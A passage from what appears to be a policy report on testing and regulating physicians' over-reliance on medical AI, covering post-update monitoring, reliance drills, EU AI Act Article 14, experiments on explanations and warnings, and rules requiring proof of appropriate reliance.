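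The company can deal with this by writing a user test into the plan. It could commit to one whenever the rate of false outlines changes by more than a stated amount, and release the new version only if physicians still reject enough of its wrong outputs. It should compare the new version with both the version it is replacing and the last version it tested with users. Otherwise, five small updates could add up to a large change that no single comparison would show.

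FDA also asks how the company will monitor the device after an update, how it will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. Restoring the old algorithm doesn't immediately restore physicians' old habits, so a company that withdraws an update may need to monitor their reliance on the device for a while afterwards.

### Watching reliance in real use

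In *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) argue that IEC 62366-1 and similar frameworks focus on the laboratory and neglect how people adapt to AI over months. They cite a Google Health field study in Thai clinics, where software screened eye images for damage from diabetes. The software rejected many images as too poor in quality, although human readers could have assessed them. Staff had more work and stress, and patients waited longer. A laboratory test that used only clear images would have missed these problems.

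The criticism is partly unfair to FDA, which expects a simulation to include noise, poor light and interruptions. But a physician cannot gain six months of experience with the product in one simulated session, so the company also needs evidence from hospitals.

#### Override rates

The easiest evidence to collect is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that users reject, because the software can log it automatically. But it is hard to interpret without knowing which outputs were wrong, since the same rate can occur when users accept many errors or when they reject correct outputs. In the hospital above, the software was wrong about 5 percent of X-rays before any update. If physicians override 3 percent of its outputs, they must be accepting at least two-fifths of its errors, even if every override is justified. If an update cuts the errors to 2 percent and the override rate stays at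 3 percent, at least a third of the overrides are mistakes.

A sudden change in the override rate is still a good reason to investigate. Because the pneumothorax software withholds its output until the physician has recorded a reading, its log can also show how often physicians change their minds and how long they look at the X-ray first.

#### Audits of sampled cases

To find out which outputs were wrong, the hospital needs an independent reading of the X-rays. It already has one for many of them, because a radiologist reports on them after the emergency physician has acted. The radiologist has to read them without seeing the software's output, or the same false outline might mislead both doctors. The audit must include cases in which the physician agreed with the software, because those are where over-reliance occurs.

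CT scans give a more reliable answer, but an audit limited to patients who had one would be misleading. Physicians tend to order a scan when they have doubts, so the audit would miss many cases where they confidently accepted a wrong output.

Small samples are also a problem. One hospital has only about 20 missed pneumothoraces a year. If its physicians accepted ten of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the acceptance rate would run from 27 to 73 percent. The manufacturer would have to combine results from many hospitals to detect any change that wasn't drastic.

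#### Observation on site

An observer in the department can find causes that a log can't record. For example, a nurse might enter a reading and call out the score before the physician has looked. People may behave better with an observer present, so a few long visits are probably more useful than many short ones.

Wekenborg and colleagues propose adding brief questions on a phone or in the software, wearable sensors that measure signs of stress, and video of staff at work. They had not yet tested this toolkit as a whole, and filming staff near patients raises privacy problems. The toolkit would also measure users' experience better than their judgement, because a relaxed, satisfied physician may be accepting every output.

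Questions about trust might be more useful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that people accept more wrong recommendations when their trust is high and reject more right ones when it is low. If that holds for emergency physicians, a steady rise in reported trust without a rise in accuracy would be an early warning that they may be accepting more wrong recommendations.

### Reliance drills

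When software is rarely wrong, all these methods have few errors to work with. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose *reliance drills*, in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output and checks whether the user follows it. They base the drills on phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails.

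The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to insert, then assesses the risk and runs the drill. Afterwards it checks for harm and helps those who missed the mistake, first with a simple warning, then with training or a change in procedures if the problem persists. In the researchers' medical example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and the drill inserts a small but important medical error into about one draft in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the system blocks it. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent.

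That safeguard works because the email has to pass through the software, whereas a physician can insert a chest drain without it. If a drill put a false outline on a real patient's X-ray, the physician might reach the bedside before anyone stepped in, and hiding a correct outline could be fatal. Hunter and colleagues accept that some settings are too dangerous for live drills and need a separate training environment. For the pneumothorax software, the hospital could use old X-rays in short sessions during quiet periods. These drills would be less surprising, but they would put no patient at risk.

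Hunter and colleagues show that a chatbot can generate convincing false medical advice when instructed to mislead. Deliberately deceptive errors may be harder to catch than the software's normal ones, so the hospital should test with real mistakes the software has made, as in a validation test.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. A failed drill doesn't prove this by itself, so the hospital also needs unaided readings of the same images for comparison.

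Drills are better for assessing a department than for grading individuals. At one drill per 1,000 X-rays, a physician who reads 2,000 a year faces two. A physician who accepts a quarter of wrong outputs would fail at least one drill 44 percent of the time, while one who accepts half would pass both 25 percent of the time. Fifty physicians would provide 100 results, enough for a rough estimate of the department's rate.

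Drills raise ethical problems even when patients are safe. The hospital is deceiving its staff, who may become anxious if they constantly expect a trick, or may turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. Some will overcorrect and reject good advice, which could harm more patients than the original problem. Hospitals should tell staff in advance that drills take place, but not when, and explain each one afterward. Managers should not use the results for discipline, because physicians who fear punishment will learn to spot drills instead of errors.

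Nobody yet knows whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial, with about 150 medical students, for others to run. Until there are results, a hospital has better reason to use drills to measure over-reliance than to expect them to correct it.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

In its flowchart, FDA already directs companies to consider changes to the interface, labelling, training, users and setting. For the other changes below, a company has to rely on its own procedures, and it should decide in advance how large a change must be to count.

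| Change | Reason to test again | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| **The threshold for outlines moves** | A missing outline no longer means what physicians have learned it means | Missed collapses and correct outlines |
| **False outlines or misses become much more or less common** | Habits formed at the old rate no longer fit | Acceptance of right and wrong outputs, with experienced users |
| **The new version fails on cases the old one got right** | Physicians trust the software most where it used to succeed | X-rays with the new errors |
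| **Several small updates have accumulated** | Each may be harmless, but together they may change behaviour | The current version against the last one tested with users |
| **The software moves to new equipment or patients** | Its errors may be more frequent or harder to recognise | Accuracy first, then reliance if the errors have changed |
| **A new group of users starts relying on it** | They may be less able to spot a wrong output | All critical tasks, with that group |
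| **Physicians see the output before making their own reading** | They lose a protection that was part of the original test | Missed collapses and false outlines |
| **The wording, display or training changes** | Users may interpret the same output differently | The affected tasks |
| **Override rates or reading times shift while accuracy stays the same** | The users have probably changed, even if the product has not | An audit, then a reliance test if the audit confirms the shift |
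| **A user accepts a wrong output and a patient is seriously harmed or nearly so** | A risk control may have failed | A scenario based on the incident |
| **Physicians have used the software for a year without a new test** | The original participants had no long experience of it | Reliance among regular users |

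## Requiring information instead of testing its effect

Most AI laws require companies to give users information, but not to test whether it makes any difference. They don't require the interface tests this report has recommended, either before sale or after important changes.

### What each kind of rule makes a company prove

Suppose the maker of the pneumothorax software knows that it often misses small collapses at the top of the lung. A law could respond in at least three ways:

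| The law requires | The company has to show | The company fails if |
|---|---|---|
| **A warning** | The manual or screen contains it | The warning is missing or wrong |
| **Understanding of the warning** | Physicians can explain what the software tends to miss | Too many can't explain it |
| **Appropriate reliance** | Physicians still find enough of the collapses that the software misses | Too many send those patients home |

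The first row is an information mandate, and the other two are outcome test mandates. FDA's rules for over-the-counter heart software belong mostly in the second row, because they require proof that people can interpret the output.

A company can meet a requirement to provide information and still fail a test of that information's effect. A physician may never read the warning, or may be able to recite it and still trust an unmarked X-ray at four in the morning. Under an information mandate, two companies with the same warning are equally compliant, even if physicians catch three times as many errors with one product as with the other, because the lawmaker has assumed that the warning works and doesn't require anyone to check.

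### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known rule on over-reliance is in the EU AI Act. The Act imposes duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on *deployers*, which use them. For the pneumothorax software, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI in many products that need outside assessment under EU safety law, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The pneumothorax software would be high-risk because a notified body has to assess it as a medical device.

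According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
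- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

An inspector can check the last two by looking at the product. A physician can always ignore an outline, so the pneumothorax software complies almost automatically. Awareness of automation bias is much harder to inspect. The provider has to make awareness possible, the physician has to become aware, and the awareness has to change what the physician does with a wrong outline, which is the result that matters. The wording covers only the first step, or the first two if read generously.

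The same article sets a firmer rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule prescribes what people do, but it doesn't require evidence that the second person catches false matches.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific requirements for human involvement. It also identifies effective oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

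### Who has to make overseers aware

The most detailed legal study of the awareness duty is Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. The drafting history doesn't explain why. The European Parliament had cited experiments on automation bias in an earlier opinion, but the final text omits that explanation.

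They mainly object that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Research links automation bias to the design of the screen, but also to tiredness, workload, training, time pressure and whether people must account for their decisions. Article 14 addresses only the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, even though over-reliance occurs in the hospital, which controls most of the other factors.

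Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap with Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They argue that this should include making staff aware of automation bias, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, and a hospital could reasonably reply that lawmakers would have named it there if they had meant to include it.

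Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification, which a sentence about automation bias in the manual would satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and a provider cannot know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether its measures work. In their view, the article should require measures that make automation bias less likely.

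Such measures can go too far. A provider worried about fines might fill the screen with so many doubts about the output that overseers reject good advice. The provider would look careful, but the hospital and its patients would bear the consequences of the extra mistakes. The Act doesn't name *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a preference for human error over handing decisions to machines. That preference is hard to defend when a physician dismisses a correct outline of a collapsed lung, since the patient is no better off because the mistake was human.

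### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Awareness is a state of mind, and courts usually infer states of mind from conduct, as they do with intent in criminal cases. The obvious conduct here is over-reliance, which a single case rarely proves. A physician who accepted one false outline might have been biased, or might have looked carefully and made the same mistake as the software.

Proving automation bias would usually require evidence from many decisions and preferably an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting an oversight process after a failure would usually be too expensive. They doubt that a standard questionnaire will solve the problem soon, since psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. For now, they consider expert testimony the practical option. A psychologist could review what the provider told overseers about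 the bias, or check time stamps for signs of inattention. If a hospital's log showed that physicians spent two seconds on most X-rays before accepting the output, the expert would probably not need an experiment.

Another obstacle is that the right answer may be unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the selection is unfair by the provider's own measure. The overseer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics. (Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100 percent, so the figure is weak evidence in such a small group.) Without an agreed right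 answer, nobody can say whether the overseer relied on the software too much.

These objections are weaker in some cases than in others. For the pneumothorax software, a CT scan can establish the right answer, and the company probably has to run a reader study for FDA anyway, so testing reliance before sale would add much less to the cost than a re-enactment in court would. Even in hiring, some errors are clear. If the software misreads a qualified nurse's CV and rejects her as unlicensed, a test can measure how many recruiters notice.

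Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a machine's actual influence on a decision already matters. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scores, the EU's highest court considered whether the score had decisively shaped the lender's decision, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

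Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people interact with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep their measures up to date. They call empirical testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect little willingness to require it for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. A checklist would improve on a bare notice, but it would describe what usually works rather than what works on a particular screen. In an earlier version of the paper, Laux and Ruschemeier concluded that it remains uncertain whether lawmakers considered awareness alone an adequate remedy.

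### Whether the Act requires tests with users

Article 14 doesn't mention testing, but the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The tests must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in that section of the Act, including those in Article 14. Article 9 also ranks design above information as a risk control, much as ISO 14971 does.

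Together, the two articles seem to require providers to test whether overseers can oversee the system effectively. That seems hard to do without any overseers. But neither article mentions users as test participants, and testing in real-world conditions is optional. A provider could define its metric as "the warning appears on every screen", test for that, and record a pass. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument about effectiveness counts against such a metric, but no court has yet had to choose between the two readings.

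The European standards now in preparation may settle more of this than the Act does. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a May draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has chapters on testing and on the order of risk controls. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels. It defines foreseeable misuse to include unintentional behaviour by all relevant types of user. A provider therefore couldn't exclude over-reliance from its analysis just because it was unintentional.

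The draft on human oversight is more specific. The edition from the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias" after one on awareness of that bias. That heading goes further than the Act's text, but it doesn't specify who takes part in the test or what counts as a pass. Each clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a method. The draft can also change, since DIN's public consultation ran until October 7, 2026.

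Even a strict final clause wouldn't make user testing compulsory. As with medical devices, following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of compliance, but the provider may try to show compliance another way. A notified body could still ask a provider that skipped the test for other evidence.

#### When the duties apply

None of this binds high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July, partly because the standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, gives these dates:

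| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| **Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education** | December 2, 2027 |
| **AI in regulated products covered by Annex I** | August 2, 2028 |

The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the second date covers medical devices, so it applies to the pneumothorax software. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical recommendations on human oversight.

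The July amendments could also narrow the duties for medical software. The Commission can now limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. It is doubtful that device law gives equivalent protection against over-reliance, because its wording on use error is general. If the Commission treated the protections as equivalent, it would remove the only explicit mention of automation bias that applies to medical software.

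Another amendment shows lawmakers moving towards weaker requirements. The Act used to require companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy. The European Union says it made the change because the duty burdened companies, especially small ones. The original duty required only best efforts, but the amendment removed the level of literacy those efforts were meant to reach.

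### Whether information changes reliance

Experiments have found that warnings and explanations can make people either more or less likely to reject wrong outputs, which is a reason to test their effect.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports a large early trial with clinicians. The 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with a sound AI model and three with a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see explanations, which highlighted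 areas of the X-ray. With the biased model, the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, which should have alerted participants that the model was unreliable.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0 percent of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound AI** | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| **Biased AI** | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

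The biased model lowered participants' performance by about 11 points, far more than the sound model raised it. Explanations recovered only about 2 of those points (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), though the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. Even at the top of that interval, participants with explanations would have done about 4 points worse than with no AI. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer errors, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the errors that remain.

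#### Explanations that persuade

In a later experiment, *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, most of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a *local* explanation, which marked the suspicious area on the image and was very similar to the outline in the pneumothorax software. Others saw a *global* explanation, which compared the image with examples from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians with local explanations were right 92.8 percent of the time, and those with global explanations 85.3 percent. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6 and 26.1 percent of the time, respectively.

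Marking the area made good advice more persuasive and didn't protect against bad advice. Some of the cases may have been hard, and no group read the same X-rays unaided, so the low figures for wrong advice don't measure over-reliance by themselves. But they show why a company can't assume that an outline helps physicians check the software. An outline shows where the software found something, and a skin fold looks more like a collapsed lung when it is outlined.

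FDA's AI draft guidance warns that explanations can mislead users unless the manufacturer has validated them for those users. A new explanation can cause use errors of its own, so a law that requires explanations but not testing could make a product more dangerous.

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, bad predictions swayed participants even when explanations were on the screen. Since nobody saw the predictions without the explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations made things better or worse.

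#### When information helps

Information seems to work best when it makes an output easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave online participants mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation let people check the AI's route much faster than they could solve the maze themselves. When checking took nearly as much effort as solving, people had little reason to check.

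Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, for which 308 participants answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made people rely more on the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources they could look up or when its explanation contradicted itself.

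For the pneumothorax software, the equivalent of a source might be an enlarged view of the suspected lung edge. If the fine markings of the lung continue beyond the line, the line is probably a skin fold. A physician could check that in seconds, whereas with a plain outline they would still have all the checking to do. Testing would be needed to find out whether physicians would use the view.

Statements of uncertainty can also help if they are about the particular answer. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 404 people in which an AI answered medical questions. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and got more answers right. Wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A lawyer drafting a disclosure rule would probably treat the two phrases as equivalent.

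Disclosing a weakness can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied AI whose displayed confidence didn't match its accuracy. People had trouble noticing the mismatch. Information that helped them recognise it reduced over-reliance, but also made them distrust the AI and ignore useful advice. Measuring only over-reliance would have made the disclosure look successful.

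#### Awareness and training

The closest test of what Article 14 is meant to achieve comes from Pakistan. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six cases with a chatbot's recommendations available. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the group given sound recommendations.

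The trial was small and included no untrained physicians, so the training may have prevented a larger drop. But these physicians had far more preparation than a notice in a manual provides, and wrong advice still misled them.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The average effects were small, as one would expect if some displays help and others mislead. This result gives a regulator no reason to ban explanations or to accept one as a safeguard without evidence from its users.

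### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider examined rules that require information about loans, medical treatments, online contracts and much else, and concluded that such rules usually fail to improve people's decisions.

Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it. A single form may hold more than anyone can absorb, and people must divide their attention among many forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't think simpler wording solves this, because a shorter form doesn't make a complicated choice simple.

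They also explain that lawmakers keep passing disclosure rules because these rules cost the government little and offend almost nobody, which makes them an easy response to a scandal. Once a rule exists, the pressure for something more effective may fade.

Much of their evidence concerns consumers making unfamiliar choices, such as taking out a mortgage. An emergency physician is an expert who uses the same software hundreds of times and could learn from a good warning. But the physician also works with many other systems, each with its own alerts, and has very little time. If a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and each comes with a warning that takes five seconds to read, physicians would spend about 28 hours a year reading it. They will probably stop reading it within a week.

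### The case for information duties

Information duties have real advantages, and several don't depend on changing what a physician does at the bedside.

Information requirements are easy for a company to meet. A test of reliance may need dozens of physicians and months of work, while a company can disclose a newly discovered weakness the same day. If a hospital reports that the software fails on images from one type of X-ray machine, other hospitals need to know before anyone has run a study.

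The required information is also useful to people other than physicians. A hospital can compare detection rates before buying, an auditor can check whether performance has declined, and a court can find out what the company knew. These users have more time than physicians and often more statistical training. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the practical route to enforcement, and that testimony depends on the documentation and logs that the Act also requires.

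Information lets physicians use their professional judgement. A physician who knows that the software misses small collapses at the top of the lung can look there again when a tall young man, the typical patient with this condition, has sudden chest pain. A pass mark is based on average behaviour, so it can't be adapted to an individual patient.

Finally, lawmakers can require information even where nobody knows how to run a fair test. In the hiring example, people may never agree on which candidates deserved an interview. A regulator can still require the provider to disclose selection rates, and rejected candidates can use them to challenge the result.

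These are good reasons to require information, but they don't show that the information controls the risk of over-reliance. A detection rate that helps a hospital's purchasing department may not help a physician in the middle of a night shift. A company that lists a warning as a risk control is claiming that the warning changes how physicians act, and it needs evidence of that effect.

### Combining the two

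Testing and disclosure also depend on each other. A good reliance test has to include the software's errors among its cases, so its designers need to know where the software fails, how often, and with what scores. A hospital needs the same data to judge whether the company's result applies to its own patients and equipment. FDA's AI draft includes an example of a *model card* (a short structured description of a model) and an example of a public summary that contains one.

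A company can test a disclosure in the same way as any other part of the interface. Suppose the maker of the pneumothorax software randomly assigns physicians to three versions of the screen and measures reliance with the two ratios described earlier. The results, which are invented, might be:

| Text on the screen | Physicians keep a right answer when the software is wrong | Physicians correct a wrong answer when the software is right |
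|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 60% | 80% |
| **"The AI may be wrong"** | 62% | 78% |
| **"Often misses small collapses at the top of the lung"** | 75% | 79% |

The general warning made almost no difference. The specific warning prevented more than a third of the cases in which physicians abandoned a right answer, and it barely reduced how often they accepted good advice. If that acceptance rate had fallen to 60 percent, the warning would mainly have made physicians suspicious, and the company would have to weigh the extra missed corrections against the errors avoided.

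By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent takes about 33 physicians per group if each provides eight usable judgements. Three groups therefore need about 100 physicians, or somewhat more to allow for the extra comparisons. Recruiting that many to test every sentence in a manual would be excessive, but it is reasonable for a warning that is the company's main protection against a missed collapse.

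## Writing a rule that requires proof of appropriate reliance

The maker of the pneumothorax software could run such a comparison today, but no current law clearly requires it to show that physicians resist wrong outputs. Several scholars have proposed laws that would require this, and regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars already demand some proof of how people behave when using a product.

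### Green's presumption against human oversight

Laws often let a government agency use a risky algorithm as long as an official checks its output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the checking expected of them. The official's presence still makes the algorithm look safe, and it lets vendors and agencies escape responsibility for harm the algorithm does.

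Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring agencies to presume that human oversight is ineffective until they have evidence that it works. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. It would then have to show in experiments that people can oversee the algorithm, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would do the job. It would also need a plan for monitoring, and the public would have to review and approve the whole case before the agency could adopt the system.

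The presumption matters most when nobody has any evidence. At present the agency can usually go ahead then, but under Green's rule it would have to wait. Walter (2023) argued similarly, while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, that the law should use people as monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Lawmakers have mostly done the opposite. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard that US policymakers are adopting by default.

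US federal agencies have a related duty. A 2025 White House budget office memo requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026, *The Law of Evaluation*). The memo also recommends human review of decisions made with AI, the safeguard that Green wants agencies to test first.

Green's rule has two gaps when applied to a product like the pneumothorax software. It puts the duty on the organisation that uses the algorithm, but a public hospital can't redesign the screen. It also requires "evidence that oversight works" without specifying how many mistakes a physician has to catch, so somebody still has to decide that.

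### Willis's comprehension requirements

Lauren Willis, a law professor and former litigator for the US Federal Trade Commission, puts the duty on the seller. She writes about consumer finance, where companies can comply with every disclosure rule while their customers remain confused. One US rule barred banks from charging overdraft fees on card payments unless the customer had opted in. Banks responded with marketing that pushed customers to opt in, and many low-income customers ended up no better off.

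Willis (2015), in *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, proposes regulating results, as emissions standards do for pollution. Under the more detailed version she gives in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Quest for Consumer Comprehension* (2015), a financial company would have to pay a third party to test random samples of its real customers, and show that those customers understood the costs, benefits and risks when they made their decision. The company could choose how to achieve this, such as by writing a better explanation or selling a simpler product.

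Willis, Hastak and King (2018), in *Customer Confusion Audits*, developed the idea for Australia's financial regulator. They call the tests *confusion audits* and add *confusion caps*, limits on the share of a company's customers who may be confused about a key fact. They insist on testing real customers because small changes in conditions can undo laboratory results. In one experiment, a new mortgage form helped people tell a fixed interest rate from an adjustable one, but not when the experimenter made small talk while they read.

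Their evidence also shows how hard it would be to set a cap on the share of users who misunderstand a product. Adding an interactive slider to a credit card website raised the share of people who realised they would pay a fee to transfer a balance from about a third to nearly three-fifths. A cap of 10 percent would have failed both versions of the site, while a cap of 50 percent would have approved the version with the slider, even though more than two-fifths of people still didn't know about the fee.

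Willis concedes that understanding may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. Her 2015 article therefore offers a suitable-use standard as an alternative to a comprehension standard. For AI output, suitable use is the better model because it covers reliance as well as understanding. Nobody has yet tried her system across a whole market. Willis acknowledges in *Consumer-Facing Competition Remedies* that the effectiveness of such remedies in competition law "remains to be seen".

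### Proposals to test the person and the AI together

More recent proposals, some of them from industry, treat the person and the AI as one system. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or the research contractor IQVIA, describes a voluntary framework for AI agents in drug development. A company using it first rates the risk as if nobody were checking the agent, then specifies human review as a control and validates it along with the rest of the workflow. The company therefore can't lower its risk rating just by adding a reviewer to the workflow diagram. It needs more evidence when the agent is more autonomous, could do more harm to patients, or takes actions that are harder to reverse or trace. But the framework is new, and its developers say that others still need to check whether different assessors would reach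 the same result with it.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) sets the strictest standard. An organisation should keep a human-AI workflow only if the workflow performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. After deployment, the organisation doesn't see how either would have performed alone, so it picks some cases at random and has a person or the AI redo them alone. The workflow passes if the lower confidence limit for its advantage is above a chosen margin in both comparisons.

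When Khosravi and Huo reanalysed data from six clinical settings, no workflow passed, because clinicians did better with the AI than without it but the AI alone did better still. As a condition of sale, this standard would have kept six helpful products off the market. A better legal minimum would require only that clinicians do better with the AI than without it. If the AI alone does better still, that is a reason to ask what the clinician contributes, but a hospital may have good reasons not to let software decide on its own to insert a chest drain.

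FDA has raised the same questions without settling them. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, as quoted by Digital Health Insights, suggests that a device might have to match a reference clinician, or that FDA might judge the clinician and device together "as a human-AI team". FDA says the paper doesn't address whether these approaches would need new legal powers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, Gerke, Babic, Evgeniou and Cohen had already urged FDA to take a "system view" and evaluate how a device interacts with human decisions and clinical workflows, but regulators have not fully adopted it.

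In Europe, the debate is about how to check the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time, which an auditor can do without observing any users. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template that developers, deployers and regulators can use to document oversight and assess whether it is effective and feasible. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors and override the outputs they should.

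That paper suggests a compromise in which auditors use a checklist first and add an experiment if the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer to the wrong question, such as whether physicians are able to ignore an outline. A better rule would require the experiment when the possible harm is severe enough.

### Three rules that already demand results

| | Nonprescription drugs (US) | Airliner flight decks | Driver assistance (UN Regulation 171) |
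|---|---|---|---|
| **What the maker has to show** | People understand the label and can tell whether the drug suits them | A trained crew can do its tasks safely and manage foreseeable errors | The system notices an inattentive driver, warns them and reacts if they don't respond |
| **Who sets the threshold** | The company proposes a target and FDA reviews it | The maker and the authority agree on the evidence, with no numerical pass mark | The regulation, partly in seconds |
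| **Main weakness** | People report their own behaviour badly | Assumptions about pilots can replace tests of pilots | Attention is only a stand-in for catching errors |

#### Nonprescription drugs

Before a company can sell a prescription drug over the counter, FDA usually wants evidence that ordinary people can choose and use it correctly without a doctor. In a *label comprehension study*, participants, including some who read poorly, answer questions about the label. In a *self-selection study*, participants decide whether the drug is right for them, and researchers check each decision against the participant's medical history. Sometimes FDA also wants an *actual-use trial*, in which people take the drug home and use it. For each important message on the label, the company proposes a target for the share of participants who understand it, often around 90 percent, and sets a higher target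 where a mistake would be more dangerous.

The separation between the first two studies is worth copying because people can understand that a drug is unsuitable for anyone with liver disease and still choose it for themselves. Merck tried for years to get permission to sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription. FDA refused, most recently in 2008, after too many study participants chose the drug against the label's advice, a problem that a test of understanding alone could have missed.

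In the actual-use trial for Opill, a contraceptive pill, nearly 30 percent of participants reported taking more pills than the researchers had given them. A tester should therefore record what people do rather than ask them afterwards, which is easier with software because it can log every reading. FDA still approved the pill in 2023, judging that its benefits outweighed the doubts, so requiring an outcome test doesn't remove the regulator's discretion.

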